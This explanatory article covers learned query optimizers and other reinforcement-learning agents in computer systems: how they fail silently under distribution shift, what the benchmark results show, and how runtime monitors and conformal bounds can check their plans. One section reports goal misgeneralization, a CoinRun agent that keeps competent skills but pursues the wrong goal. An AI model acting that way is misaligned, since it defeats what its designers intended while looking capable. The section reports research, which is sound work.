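# Reinforcement-learning agents inside computer systems: how they fail when conditions shift, and how they can be assured

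## What it means for a learned agent to run part of a computer system

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Researchers have applied it to decisions inside computer systems that hand-written rules used to make, such as which bitrate a video player requests next, how fast a sender puts packets on a network, which machine gets a job, and in what order a database combines its tables. The trained program, called an agent, makes these decisions continually and mostly without a person watching. It is vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or system behaviour in training and those in use. Under shift, an agent can keep making valid decisions that are much worse than the old rule's without producing an error.

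### An agent that orders joins

A database keeps its data in tables and answers many queries by joining tables two at a time, matching rows of one with rows of the other. Every order of joins gives the same answer, but some orders produce more intermediate rows and so keep the user waiting longer. A component called the query optimizer chooses the full sequence of operations, which is called the query plan.

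*Learning to Optimize Join Queries With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses a query over three tables: employees, positions and salaries. Employees link to positions by rank, and positions link to salaries by a code. The state, which is the information available to the agent when it decides, is a graph with a node for each table and an edge between each pair of linked tables. In each action, the agent picks an edge and merges its two nodes into one, which represents a join. The reward is the negative of that join's cost. The policy is the learned rule that maps each graph to the next join.

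Suppose that joining employees with positions costs 100 and adding salaries then costs 10, while joining positions with salaries costs 90 and adding employees then costs 50. A policy that always takes the cheapest join on offer starts with the 90 and pays 140 in total. The dearer start leads to 110. To find it, the agent needs a value function, an estimate of what will follow from a state. In general this is the total reward the agent can expect if it keeps to its policy; here it is the lowest cost still to pay, V(G), from a graph G:

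Q(G, c) = J(c) + V(G′), and V(G) = the smallest Q(G, c) over all available joins c.

J(c) is the cost of join c, and G′ is the graph after it. Q is 110 for the employees–positions join and 140 for the other, so an agent that knew Q exactly could minimize the total cost by choosing the join with the lowest Q at each step. Nobody can tabulate Q for every possible query, so DQ, the optimizer that Krishnan and colleagues built, trains a neural network to predict Q from features of the graph and the join. The network returns a number for any graph, including graphs quite unlike those in its training data.

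Designers also choose when to give the agent a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Join Order Enumeration* (Marcus and Papaemmanouil, 2018) describes ReJOIN, a prototype whose agent receives a reward of zero for every join except the last. After the last join, the reward is one divided by the cost that the database's own cost model predicts for the complete join order. ReJOIN uses this prediction instead of measured running time because an untrained agent's plans are so bad that executing them all would take too long.

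Some learned components do less than this. A contextual bandit picks one option for a given situation and observes only that option's reward. Choosing one complete plan from a shortlist is such a task, with no later states to consider. A supervised predictor learns from labelled examples to estimate a quantity, such as how many rows a join will produce, and ordinary code makes the decision.

### Why anyone would replace the rules

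Hand-written optimizers go wrong too, sometimes badly. In *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) review their 2015 experiments with the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 queries over the IMDb film database. All the systems they tested misjudged the sizes of intermediate results, often by a factor of ten or more for the larger joins. In PostgreSQL 9.4, a widely used open-source database, these errors kept roughly 10% of the queries from finishing in a reasonable time. A common cause is the assumption that a query's conditions are independent. For example, every Accord is a Honda, so a query for cars with model Accord returns the same rows if it also asks for make Honda. An optimizer that assumes independence multiplies the fraction of cars that are Accords by the fraction that are Hondas, and so expects far too few rows.

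Shortcuts in the search can also lead to bad plans. Many optimizers consider only plans that add one table at a time to a single growing result. Krishnan and colleagues found that this restriction at most doubled the cost on the benchmark under one cost model. Under models in which large joins spill to disk or can reuse earlier work, it raised the cost to almost 50 times the optimum. A conventional optimizer also keeps no record of how its plans performed, so it can repeatedly choose the same bad plan, as Marcus and Papaemmanouil point out.

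Learning supplies the missing feedback. In a controlled test on PostgreSQL, ReJOIN trained on 103 benchmark queries. Its plans were far worse than the built-in optimizer's at first, but after about 8,000 episodes it began to find plans with lower predicted cost. On ten queries not used in training, the predicted cost of its plans was 20% lower on average, and 2% higher in the worst case. These results are encouraging, but ten queries reveal little about rare failures. If one query in a hundred went badly wrong, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

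In *Query Optimization in the Wild* (June 2026), Tian of Microsoft reports that companies still hesitate to put learned query optimizers into production. This is partly because a model trained on past queries risks regressions, cases where it does worse than the system it replaced, once the workload changes. The learned components that do reach production mostly adjust the existing optimizer rather than replace it. Tian also reports that the aim of query optimization in general has moved from finding the best plan to avoiding really bad ones. By that standard, the worst plan in a test matters more than an average saving of 20%.

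### Three sources of shift

New inputs are the simplest source of changed conditions. The database behaves as before, but a new report joins tables that no training query joined, or the data has changed. The agent may be unable to detect the change, because its input is a summary of the query, not the tables. In the simulator JoinGym (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the summary consists of the fraction of each table's rows that pass the query's filters and a list of the columns to join. Two queries can have almost identical summaries but produce intermediate results of very different sizes.

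The system's behaviour can also change while the queries stay the same. If an administrator cuts the memory available to each query, for example, a join that used to fit may spill to disk, and the same action in the same state then has a different cost. An agent trained in a simulator faces this kind of difference from the first day, which the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the reality gap. JoinGym looks up precomputed row counts for 3,300 queries instead of running them, so it can simulate thousands of queries a second on a laptop, where a single large query might take days on a commercial database. Row counts are only a proxy for running time. Wang and colleagues defend the proxy with an observation by Guy Lohman, a veteran of IBM's optimizer work, that bad cost models worsen performance by at most about 30% while wrong row counts can worsen it by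 orders of magnitude. That is probably right for ordinary conditions, but the 50-fold penalty in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, where only the cost model changed, suggests the exceptions can be large. JoinGym also caps the cost of any single join at 100 times that of the best plan, so the reward does not distinguish a join at 100 times that cost from one at 10,000 times.

Training an agent against a real database narrows the reality gap between training and deployment but does not close it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists this gap among the challenges of query optimization in Park, a research platform that trains agents against real database software.

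The third source is the agent itself. Its early choices determine which states it meets later, and one unusual join can leave it with a partial plan of a kind it never trained on. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyse this problem for agents that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each of T steps carries a loss between 0 and 1. If errors did not lead to further errors, the extra loss would be about Tε. The guaranteed bound is only T²ε, and on some problems the loss does grow at that order. For 16 joins, enough for the largest queries in the Join Order Benchmark, and an error rate of 1%, the two figures are 0.16 and 2.56. An RL agent trains in states that its own choices produce, which removes much of the problem while conditions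 stay the same. The problem returns if engineers first train the agent to mimic an existing optimizer, an idea Marcus and Papaemmanouil were exploring to save training time, or if some other shift leads to the first unusual choice.

### What a good test score guarantees

Engineers usually check a trained policy on queries they kept out of training. If these test queries are independent draws from one distribution, the share that get bad plans approaches the true share under that distribution as the number of queries grows. With 10,000 test queries, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true share within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence.

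The calculation applies only to the distribution from which the test queries were drawn. Suppose the true share of bad plans is 1%, and next month a new kind of report makes up a tenth of the traffic. The overall share could then be anywhere between 0.9% and 10.9%, depending on how the policy handles the new queries, which the test did not cover. Testing more queries of the old kind would shrink the 1.4 points but not this range. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) state in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that established generalisation guarantees apply only when training and test distributions are the same. They add that a policy may still do well on unfamiliar inputs, though this is not guaranteed.

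Broader training helps up to a point. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from Berkeley, that no training set covers every situation in a changing world, and that some new situations are ambiguous given everything the agent has seen. Plaut's example is a coffee-making robot trained only on uncluttered counters, whose data are compatible with breaking a vase being good, bad or neutral. A join planner's objective is less ambiguous, but its data are just as uninformative about the row counts of a table created after training.

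### Why the failure is silent

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". An agent that chooses query plans in a database can fail this way because a slow plan still returns the right rows, so any check on the answer passes. The database also runs only the plan the agent chose, so the running time doesn't show whether a query that took 30 seconds could have taken one. Stored performance data offers a partial remedy for queries that recur. Tian describes how Microsoft's SQL Server stores past plans with their performance, detects when a changed plan runs slower, and can return to the last known good one. This doesn't help with a query that arrives for the first time, because it has no history.

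Many dashboards show averages, which can hide severe slowdowns in a few queries. Suppose 1,000 queries each take one second, and a new planner halves the time of 990 of them but makes the other ten thirty times slower. The 990 now take 495 seconds together and the ten take 300, so the total falls from 1,000 seconds to 795. The average running time falls by about a fifth, but ten users wait 30 seconds instead of one. The total would still be lower than before if each of those ten queries took 50 seconds. The 99th percentile, which engineers often watch to catch slow cases, can also miss the slowdown, because the 990th query, ranked from fastest to slowest, takes only half a second.

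Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers who keep its services running, warns of the same effect. A web service that averages 100 milliseconds can easily take five seconds on 1% of requests, and if a page depends on several such services, the slowest 1% of one service's responses can become the page's typical response time. (If the calls are independent, a page must make about 69 of them to have a 50% chance of at least one slow response, so the warning applies best to pages built from many calls.) These slow cases are called the tail, and learned planners appear prone to long tails. In JoinGym's simulations, standard RL algorithms generalised well up to the 90th percentile of cost and much worse beyond it.

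### Lost competence and wrong goals

An agent that meets unfamiliar queries and picks joins little better than at random has lost competence. An agent can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the wall. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent earns little reward in the new setting but behaves more like an agent pursuing some goal than one acting aimlessly. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

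A join planner could in principle do the same. If the best plan for every training query happened to start from the smallest table, the planner could get the highest reward by always starting there, and it might still do so on a query where that produces a terrible plan. This differs from a badly chosen reward, where the planner learns the goal its engineers set, such as minimising row counts.

The distinction matters for detection. Plaut reports that in CoinRun, several established detectors of inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs) did no better than asking for help at random. All this evidence comes from simulated games, though, and if a planner can only choose the order of joins, either failure results in a slow query. Langosco and colleagues worry that a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states. This worry is more serious for agents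 that can do more.

### When slowness becomes a safety matter

Most slow queries only cost money. An overnight sales report that takes 30 seconds instead of one uses some extra electricity, and nobody notices. A delay matters more when someone needs the answer by a certain time. Google's handbook counts a late response as an error if the service had promised a faster one, which at least makes the failure visible. A delay also matters more when it affects other users. If the ten slow queries from the example arrived together on a server that runs ten at once, they would block every other user for half a minute, and many systems degrade well before they are full. The harm also depends on what the service is for. Engineers at Google argue elsewhere that users cannot notice the last hundredth of a percent of availability because other faults mask it, but they name antilock brakes and pacemakers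 as exceptions. A hospital's record system seems closer to those exceptions than a film search does.

Engineers have four kinds of assurance against these failures. Testing on shifted data measures how the agent performs on queries, data or settings that deliberately differ from its training, but it covers only the shifts somebody thought to try. Formal verification proves that a policy meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, but guarantees nothing outside that range. A runtime monitor checks the deployed agent and, when a check fails, hands the decision to a fallback, a trusted simpler rule, though it may detect a problem only after some harm is done. Limits on what the agent may do remove the worst options regardless of its policy. Similarly, the hand-written optimizer of SCOPE, Microsoft's internal engine for very large data jobs, does not allow pairing every row of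 one table with every row of another.

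## Query planners on queries and data they were not trained on

How badly a learned query optimizer can fail depends partly on how much of the query plan it controls. Some build the whole plan, while others only choose restrictions for the database's existing optimizer. Researchers have tested both kinds on unfamiliar queries and changed data. These tests were simulations or controlled experiments on real database software, and none ran in production.

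### Why there are so many plans

A query over four tables has 24 join orders if the database adds one table at a time. The database can also join two tables, join the other two separately, and then combine the results. Some join methods treat their two inputs differently, so it matters which input comes first. Counting all of this, four tables have 120 possible trees of joins. For n tables the number is (2n − 2)! / (n − 1)!, which is about 28 trillion for 12 tables. (The formula assumes that any table can join any other. Most queries link only some pairs, which rules out many trees.)

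Each join also needs a method. A nested loop takes each row of one input and looks for matches in the other. A hash join builds a lookup table from one input and checks the rows of the other against it. A merge join sorts both inputs and reads through them together. With three methods to choose from for each of 11 joins, each of the 28 trillion trees has about 177,000 possible combinations of methods. The database must also choose a scan (a way of reading from storage) for each table, such as reading the whole table or following an index.

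Conventional optimizers avoid most of this work with dynamic programming. For each set of tables, the optimizer keeps only the plan with the lowest estimated cost, and it builds plans for larger sets from those plans. Twelve tables form only 4,095 sets, but each extra table roughly doubles that number. PostgreSQL therefore stops searching exhaustively for queries with 12 or more tables, as Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger note in *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (2024). It switches to a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters candidate plans and may miss the best one.

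### Neo and Balsa build the whole plan

Neo, which Ryan Marcus and colleagues published in 2019, replaces dynamic programming with a search guided by a learned value model. The model is a neural network that receives a query q and a partial plan P. It predicts

V(q, P) ≈ the shortest running time of any complete plan for q that contains P.

Suppose a user searches for films that have a certain keyword and were made by French companies, so the database must join the films table to a companies table and a keywords table. Neo starts with the three tables unjoined and lists the possible next steps. The network might predict 2 seconds for plans that begin with a hash join of films and companies, 3 seconds for a hash join of films and keywords, and 40 seconds for a nested loop over films and keywords. Neo takes the 2-second option, scores the ways to add the remaining table, and stops when all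 three tables are joined in a single tree. PostgreSQL runs that plan, and the measured time becomes training data for the network. Neo is a full reinforcement-learning agent because it makes a sequence of choices that determine which plans it learns from.

Balsa, which Zongheng Yang and colleagues published in 2022, has the same architecture but a different training procedure. It trains first on a database's cost estimates, then on real running times. It cuts off executions that take too long and learns only from plans that its newest network produced. Lehmann and colleagues doubt the value of starting with cost estimates. Because estimated costs and running times have very different scales, they think the network loses its early progress when training switches to running times.

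Both systems can go wrong at every step. If French companies made far more of these films than the network's training suggests, the plan predicted to take 2 seconds might take 60, and Neo has already committed to the join. The search always follows the lowest prediction, so it favours plans whose times the network underestimates. This can lead it to a bad plan, whereas an overestimate only hides a good one. If a search scores 1,000 partial plans and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a severe underestimate, about 63% of queries will involve at least one. The design does not rule out a terrible plan, because the network may pick any valid one.

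### Bao chooses restrictions

Bao, which Marcus and colleagues published in 2021, lets PostgreSQL build the query plans. It has a list of hint sets, each forbidding certain join methods or scans. PostgreSQL produces a plan under each hint set, a neural network predicts how long each plan will run, and the database executes the plan with the shortest predicted running time. Bao then measures the running time of only that plan, so it is a contextual bandit. Microsoft has used an optimizer steered in a similar way in production.

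Bao can do no worse than run the worst plan on its list, but that plan can still be slow. In the Bao paper, forbidding nested loops speeds up query 16b of the Join Order Benchmark and slows down query 24b, so the list contains a plan worth avoiding for each query.

Bao also depends on PostgreSQL's estimates. Its network receives a plan's join methods, scans, estimated row counts and estimated costs, but not which tables the plan reads. Lehmann and colleagues point out that two tables with the same number of rows can therefore produce identical inputs, though one may take much longer to join. The omission does mean that Bao needs no new kind of input when an administrator adds a table, which is an advantage over Neo and Balsa. They give every table its own position in the input, so a table created after training has none.

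Lehmann and colleagues warn that when an optimizer forces a plan on PostgreSQL through hints, the database can change the plan while running it. The network may then learn the running time of a different plan from the one it chose.

### Unfamiliar queries in simulation

JoinGym, Wang and colleagues' simulator, isolates the effect of unfamiliar queries because its database never changes. Its 3,300 queries come from 33 templates, 100 from each. A template fixes the tables and the links between them, and each query adds filters, such as a production year or a type of company. Wang and colleagues filtered each eligible column with a probability of one half and drew the filter values from lists of common values compiled partly with ChatGPT. The queries are therefore plausible searches, but they don't come from real users.

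JoinGym scores a plan by its cost multiple, which is the total number of rows in the plan's intermediate results divided by the lowest total possible for that query with the same type of plan. The table shows the agent with the lowest average test cost among those that add one table at a time and never form a Cartesian product, which pairs every row of one table with every row of another. Each figure averages ten training runs.

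| Cost multiple | Training queries | Test queries |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 5.2 | 20 |
| 95th percentile | 19 | 540 |
| 99th percentile | 2,000 | 330,000 |
| Mean | 4,400 | 18,000 |

Test queries get worse plans than training queries, by a factor of about four at the 90th percentile and 165 at the 99th. A few disastrous plans also pull the mean far above the 95th percentile. But even among training queries, one in a hundred gets a plan at least 2,000 times as costly as the best, so unfamiliar queries are not the only cause of the tail. JoinGym's cap on the cost of a single join may also contribute, since it limits the penalty for the worst joins.

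An earlier version of the paper reported only the best policy found for each algorithm and described some agents as near-optimal on training queries. One of them averaged about 1 times the optimum on training queries and 260 times the optimum on test queries. The latest version reports averages over ten runs and no longer claims near-optimal training results. An engineer can train several agents and keep the best, but the earlier result shows that an agent can be near-optimal in training and still perform far worse on test queries.

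Wang and colleagues also tested a method without reinforcement learning. For each join, it averages the fraction of row pairs kept across the training queries, then uses these averages to find the plan with the lowest estimated cost. Its mean cost multiple on test queries was 2.5 × 10⁴⁵, and they conclude that the RL agents are better by many orders of magnitude. This comparison is weak support for learning, because one average per join is probably cruder than the statistics a working database keeps, and means of that size come from a few extremely bad plans. Some agents also did worse than this method when Wang and colleagues allowed every tree shape and Cartesian products, and the worst had a mean of 4.1 × 10⁵¹ on test queries.

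When Cartesian products are banned, the algorithm in the table has a mean test cost of 18,000. When they are allowed and the rest of the task is unchanged, the mean rises to 1.7 × 10²⁵ and the 99th percentile rises from 330,000 to 7.6 million. The ban excludes some good plans, because a Cartesian product is occasionally the right choice, for example for two tiny tables. It was still clearly worthwhile for these agents, though their worst plans remained terrible even with it.

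### Unfamiliar queries on PostgreSQL

Lehmann and colleagues measured time on PostgreSQL 12.5 with five learned optimizers: Neo, Balsa, Bao, HybridQO and LEON. These times indicate how long users would wait, which row counts in a simulator do not. HybridQO searches for promising hints, has PostgreSQL turn them into candidate plans, and picks one based on its predicted running time and the uncertainty of that prediction. LEON generates plans itself and uses a supervised model to rank them.

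The test queries came from two benchmarks. The 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark belong to 33 families, each with two to six variants that join the same tables and differ in their filters. Lehmann and colleagues also took 112 queries from STACK, a benchmark over data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. They then divided the queries into training and test sets in three ways:

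- Leave-one-out sampling puts one variant from every family in the test set, so each test query has a close relative in training.
- Random sampling ignores the families and puts 20% of all queries in the test set.
- Base query sampling keeps each family together, so the optimizer has trained on no other variant of any test query.

They made three splits of each kind. Their times add up the learned model's computation, PostgreSQL's planning and the execution. They leave out network delay, which can be significant for fast queries but which an optimizer cannot directly influence. They ran each query three times and kept the third result, since a query runs faster once its data is in memory. (The second run was on average 14.6% faster than the first.)

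PostgreSQL's own optimizer did best overall. On the leave-one-out splits of the Join Order Benchmark, the test queries took about 30 seconds to execute with PostgreSQL, Bao or HybridQO. Bao took another 8.5 seconds to plan, which made it 25% slower in total. HybridQO cut execution time by 2.5 seconds but added 1.4 seconds of computation. Neo took 93 seconds and Balsa 134, and Lehmann and colleagues reported total times 286% and 411% longer than PostgreSQL's. LEON's plans ran in 58 seconds, but LEON took 9.6 hours to choose them.

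On the random splits, Bao's plans ran in 25 seconds against PostgreSQL's 28, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neo and Balsa matched PostgreSQL on two of the three splits. On the base query splits, Bao matched PostgreSQL only once, while HybridQO did so all three times. The optimizers that build whole plans did especially badly on one of these splits, where three test queries timed out with Neo and 15 training and test queries timed out with Balsa. Neo, Balsa and LEON had many more timeouts on STACK. HybridQO beat PostgreSQL on STACK's leave-one-out splits but had timeouts on the random ones.

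Bao and HybridQO, which have PostgreSQL construct the plans, mostly stayed close to PostgreSQL's performance, while Neo, Balsa and LEON often fell far behind. Their designs would suggest this difference. The effect of unfamiliar joins is less clear. Neo and Balsa did better against PostgreSQL on the random splits than on the leave-one-out splits, even though the leave-one-out splits should have been the easiest. A random test set from the Join Order Benchmark has only about 23 queries, so a few difficult ones can determine the result. Testers cannot identify these by counting joins, because the number of joins in this benchmark barely predicts a query's running time.

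Some of the systems also had less training than their creators intended. Bao's creators trained it on 2,500 generated queries, while Lehmann and colleagues gave it fewer than 100 and repeated them. Bao in particular might do better with more queries. Lehmann and colleagues also stopped LEON's training after 120 hours. Neo's code is not public, so they used a version from the Balsa project that Neo's creators had checked.

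### PostgreSQL's own bad plans

PostgreSQL can still choose bad plans. When Lehmann and colleagues reran the Join Order Benchmark with two kinds of scan disabled, query 28a ran 5.5 times as fast. With every scan available, PostgreSQL had therefore picked a plan far worse than another it could have built. But the same change made query 28b, a variant from the same family, 1.9 times slower. Since no single setting suits both queries, a system like Bao tries to choose the setting for each query.

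When cost estimates are wrong, a more thorough search can choose a slower plan. Query 24b took 28 milliseconds with PostgreSQL's genetic algorithm switched on, which makes the search less complete. It took 272 milliseconds with the algorithm switched off, when PostgreSQL searched exhaustively for the plan with the lowest estimated cost.

These differences also affect how much weight a published comparison deserves. The Balsa and LEON experiments ran with the same two kinds of scan disabled, and neither paper gives a reason. Disabling them significantly changed the running time of 24 queries, making some faster and others slower, so an optimizer can gain or lose against PostgreSQL because of how the experimenters configured PostgreSQL.

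Restricting the shape of plans involves a similar trade-off. HybridQO and some other learned optimizers consider only plans that add one table at a time. For queries with up to five joins, Lehmann and colleagues found that these plans were on average as fast as plans of other shapes, but the fastest plans tended to have other shapes. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid disastrously slow plans may accept that loss.

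### When the data grows

Lehmann and colleagues also tested another kind of distribution shift, in which a database doubles in size after the optimizer is trained. They deleted a random half of the films from the Join Order Benchmark's database, along with the rows in other tables that depended on them. This left the mix of values much the same. They then trained Bao models on the halved database and on the full one, using the same queries, and compared the models' plans on the full database.

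Query 31c took 8.4 seconds with half-data training, 24 times as long as the 0.35 seconds it took with full-data training. Query 17a took 12.2 seconds with half-data training and 2.7 seconds with full-data training. Query 16b timed out with one of the four half-data models, and with the other three it ran 19 seconds longer than with full-data training. Some queries ran faster with half-data training. Query 7c ran 1.9 times as fast, 26c 1.6 times and 10c 1.3 times.

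Doubling the data can change which join method is best. Without an index, a nested loop compares every row of one input with every row of the other, so its work quadruples when both inputs double. The work of a hash join only about doubles. A network trained only on smaller row counts must extrapolate to predict this difference. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the slowdowns mainly to such out-of-distribution row counts. Bao's designers left table names out of its input partly so that it could cope with changing data, and PostgreSQL's statistics were up to date in this test. Accurate inputs were not enough, however, because the model had not been trained on inputs of that size.

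The test compares Bao with a better-trained Bao, so it doesn't establish whether users would have been better off with PostgreSQL alone. But it shows that a bandit can fail silently even when every plan it can choose comes from a trusted optimizer.

### Evidence up to 2026

Later work covers more systems and more kinds of change. *LQO Evaluation*, from the Greek research group DARELab, compares seven learned optimizers with PostgreSQL 12.5 on eight benchmarks. According to its code repository, athenarc's *Learned Optimizers Benchmarking Suite*, the study is titled *What Drives Learned Optimizer Performance?* and was submitted to the EDBT/ICDT 2026 database conference.

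Results for LOGER, an RL system that Lehmann and colleagues did not test, are more favorable to learned optimizers than theirs, at least on workloads like those used in training. LOGER ran the Join Order Benchmark up to 2.11 times as fast as PostgreSQL. On TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard business benchmarks, the margin was much narrower, and some learned optimizers struggled to match PostgreSQL. The data in TPC benchmarks is close to uniform, so a hand-written optimizer's simple assumptions do little harm, and a learned optimizer has less to correct.

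DARELab also tested learned optimizers on new queries, altered table structures and data that had changed over time. Performance often fell sharply, and most systems struggled badly with joins they had not seen and with changed data. DARELab calls generalisation an unsolved problem for learned optimizers. It also found that input encodings that give every table a fixed position, as in Neo and Balsa, are fragile.

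One possible reason is how the networks represent plans internally. In Neo, Bao and Lero (a supervised system that ranks plans), DARELab found the representations of plans that sped queries up mixed together with those of plans that slowed them down. LOGER's network, which has a different structure, kept the two apart. A network that represents a good plan and a bad one in nearly the same way will have difficulty predicting different running times for them.

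The optimizers also differed in consistency. Neo's running times varied by up to 104 seconds between runs, while Bao and FASTgres, which both give hints to PostgreSQL, produced the same hints each time. Consistency is useful even when the plan is poor, because an administrator who finds a repeatable bad plan can override it.

More accurate predictions do not guarantee better plans. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really? (2025)* concerns supervised models that predict a query plan's running time. It notes that researchers had shown these models to be more accurate than traditional ones but had done little to check whether they lead to faster queries. A model that overestimates every running time tenfold still ranks the plans perfectly. A model with errors of only 20% can pick the slower of two similar plans, though this slows the query only slightly. A model that is accurate on average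 can also be very wrong about the one plan it selects.

Researchers still lack an agreed way to measure performance under shift. According to *NeurBench* (2025), earlier benchmarks each covered specific types of change and so gave only a partial view. It introduces a "drift factor", a number for how far the data or the queries have moved, so that experimenters can control the amount of change they apply. Whether a system adapts to drift is "easy to ask but surprisingly difficult to answer rigorously", Liu and Borovica-Gajic write in *Toward Drift-Aware Database Benchmarking* (2026). The question has also reached SIGMOD, one of the main database conferences, where Meng, Cong and Luo (2026) published *Are Learned DBMS Components Robust to Workload Drift?*

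### How much more training can do

These optimizers may fail because they trained on too little, in which case engineers could help by giving them more varied queries and retraining them when the data changes. Engineers can generate new training queries by combining and altering old ones. They can also hide some table and column features at random during training, so that the network learns to rely on the database's current statistics instead of recognising particular tables.

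Both methods should help with unfamiliar joins. It is less clear that they would help with growing data, because the half-data test used familiar tables and current statistics. More queries alone do not remove the tail of extreme costs either. JoinGym has almost 30 times as many queries as the Join Order Benchmark, and its best agent still produced the 330,000-fold costs in the table.

Lehmann and colleagues saw no solution for growing data except retraining the model or fine-tuning it (continuing its training on the new data). *NeurBench* also lists periodic retraining and fine-tuning among the ways learned optimizers handle changing workloads. How practical this is depends on the system. The table gives the training times Lehmann and colleagues measured, including the time spent running queries to collect data.

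| Optimizer | Join Order Benchmark | STACK |
|---|---|---|
| Bao | about 2 hours | 2 hours |
| HybridQO | about 20 hours | 12–14 hours |
| Neo | 20–40 hours | 120–140 hours |
| Balsa | 40–85 hours | 170–290 hours |
| LEON | 110–130 hours | 120–140 hours |

PostgreSQL refreshed its own statistics in 3 minutes for the film database and 16.5 minutes for STACK. A company could retrain Bao every night, but a Balsa model that takes 290 hours to train relies on information up to 12 days old when it is first used. Training also occupies a database. Balsa ran about 20,000 plans on PostgreSQL for the Join Order Benchmark, many of them presumably bad. The systems that trained longest also tended to produce the slowest results, but their designs differ, so this does not show that longer training harms any one of them.

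Better training procedures bring modest gains. DARELab found that training on simple queries before complex ones cut running time by 6.6% compared with a random order, which is useful but small compared with a query running 24 times slower. It also found that stopping after a fixed amount of training could leave a model in the middle of a significant regression, and that stopping based on the model's prediction error was more reliable. A newly retrained optimizer can therefore be worse than the one it replaces, so engineers need to test it before they switch.

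Retraining on recent queries can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses accuracy on old cases as it learns new ones. A report that runs once a year is vulnerable because its last run may have dropped out of the training data long before the next one.

Retraining comes after the change, even when it is quick and successful. If a company loads a large batch of data at nine in the morning and retrains Bao at midnight, queries run all day on plans from a model that was not trained on tables of that size. Until then, the database needs some other protection, such as a bound on a plan's running time that it can check before executing the plan.

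## Bounding a query plan's running time before it is executed

A learned optimizer's prediction of a plan's running time does not indicate how wrong it might be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a prediction into a range and controls how often the true value falls outside it. It needs only a record of the predictor's past errors, so it works with any model. *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (Liu, Giridhara and Sabek, 2025) applies it to query plans. The paper uses a statistical method partly because model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, is impractical for the number of possibilities an optimizer faces.

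### From past errors to a range

Engineers first set aside a calibration set, which is a group of queries that the optimizer did not train on. The optimizer plans these queries, the database runs the plans, and the engineers record a score for each plan:

R = |actual running time − predicted running time|.

Suppose engineers sort the scores of 19 calibration plans from smallest to largest. A new plan's score is unknown until the plan runs, but if the plan comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being in the lowest 18 places, where it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. If that calibration score is 40 ms, a plan with a predicted time of 200 ms gets a range of 160 to 240 ms.

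If K is the number of calibration plans and δ is the share of misses the user will accept, the bound C is the score at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The range is the prediction plus or minus C.

This position cannot be higher than K, because there are only K scores. The condition (K + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ K rearranges to

K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

That means at least 9 calibration plans for 90% confidence, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer plans the range is infinite. With exactly the minimum, C is the largest score in the set, so one badly mispredicted plan determines the width of every range.

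Engineers can use one bound for all plans, including partly built ones, or a separate bound for each local pattern, such as a hash join over two full-table scans. Separate bounds are tighter where the model predicts well, but each pattern needs its own minimum number of calibration plans. The optimizer must also predict running times for parts of plans, as Balsa does when it builds a plan join by join.

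Liu and colleagues also tested two optimizers that do not predict times for parts of plans. RTOS is a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses a join order and leaves the rest of the plan to PostgreSQL. Lero is a supervised model that only ranks complete plans. For both, they used PostgreSQL's cost estimates as the predictions, divided by a constant to convert them roughly to milliseconds. The ranges are still valid, but their width depends on PostgreSQL's errors in estimating the plans that RTOS and Lero chose.

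### Coverage and width

All the tests were controlled experiments on real database software. For the Join Order Benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained on 33 of the 113 queries and randomly split the other 80 into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. They also used 130 TPC-H queries for Balsa and Lero. With a 90% target, the most common coverage (the share of test plans whose running time fell inside the range) was about 90% or higher for every optimizer. Random splits of one workload satisfy the method's main assumption almost by design, so this result mostly confirms that the method was implemented correctly.

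The wider the ranges are, the less useful they are. For Balsa's three most common patterns on the Join Order Benchmark, C averaged 3,056 ms. A plan with a predicted time of 200 ms would get a range from zero to 3,256 ms, which is too wide to confirm that the plan will finish within two seconds.

A fixed width in milliseconds also suits some queries much better than others. In the *Lero* (2023) experiments, the largest slowdown against PostgreSQL on one benchmark was 246 seconds, but that was only 5.2% because the query already took more than an hour. A bound wide enough for that query would be useless for one that takes 200 ms. Engineers could instead measure errors as a percentage of the prediction, so that the range grows with the predicted running time.

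### Checking a plan while Balsa builds it

Liu and colleagues also built a runtime monitor that works during planning. The user sets a limit, such as 2,000 ms. After each step, the monitor subtracts Balsa's predicted running time from the limit to get a safety margin. If the margin is larger than C, Balsa continues. Otherwise, the monitor discards the plan and PostgreSQL plans the query from scratch. This happens before the database runs any of the query, so a discarded plan wastes only planning time.

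The score for this check measures only how far the actual time exceeds the prediction, since a plan that finishes early doesn't break the limit. With the 2,000 ms limit, C was about 32 ms. A plan predicted to take 1,950 ms has a 50 ms margin and passes, while one predicted to take 1,980 ms has a 20 ms margin and goes to PostgreSQL. This C is far below the 3,056 ms for Balsa's common patterns. Perhaps most of Balsa's large errors are overestimates, which the one-sided score leaves out, but the paper does not explain the difference.

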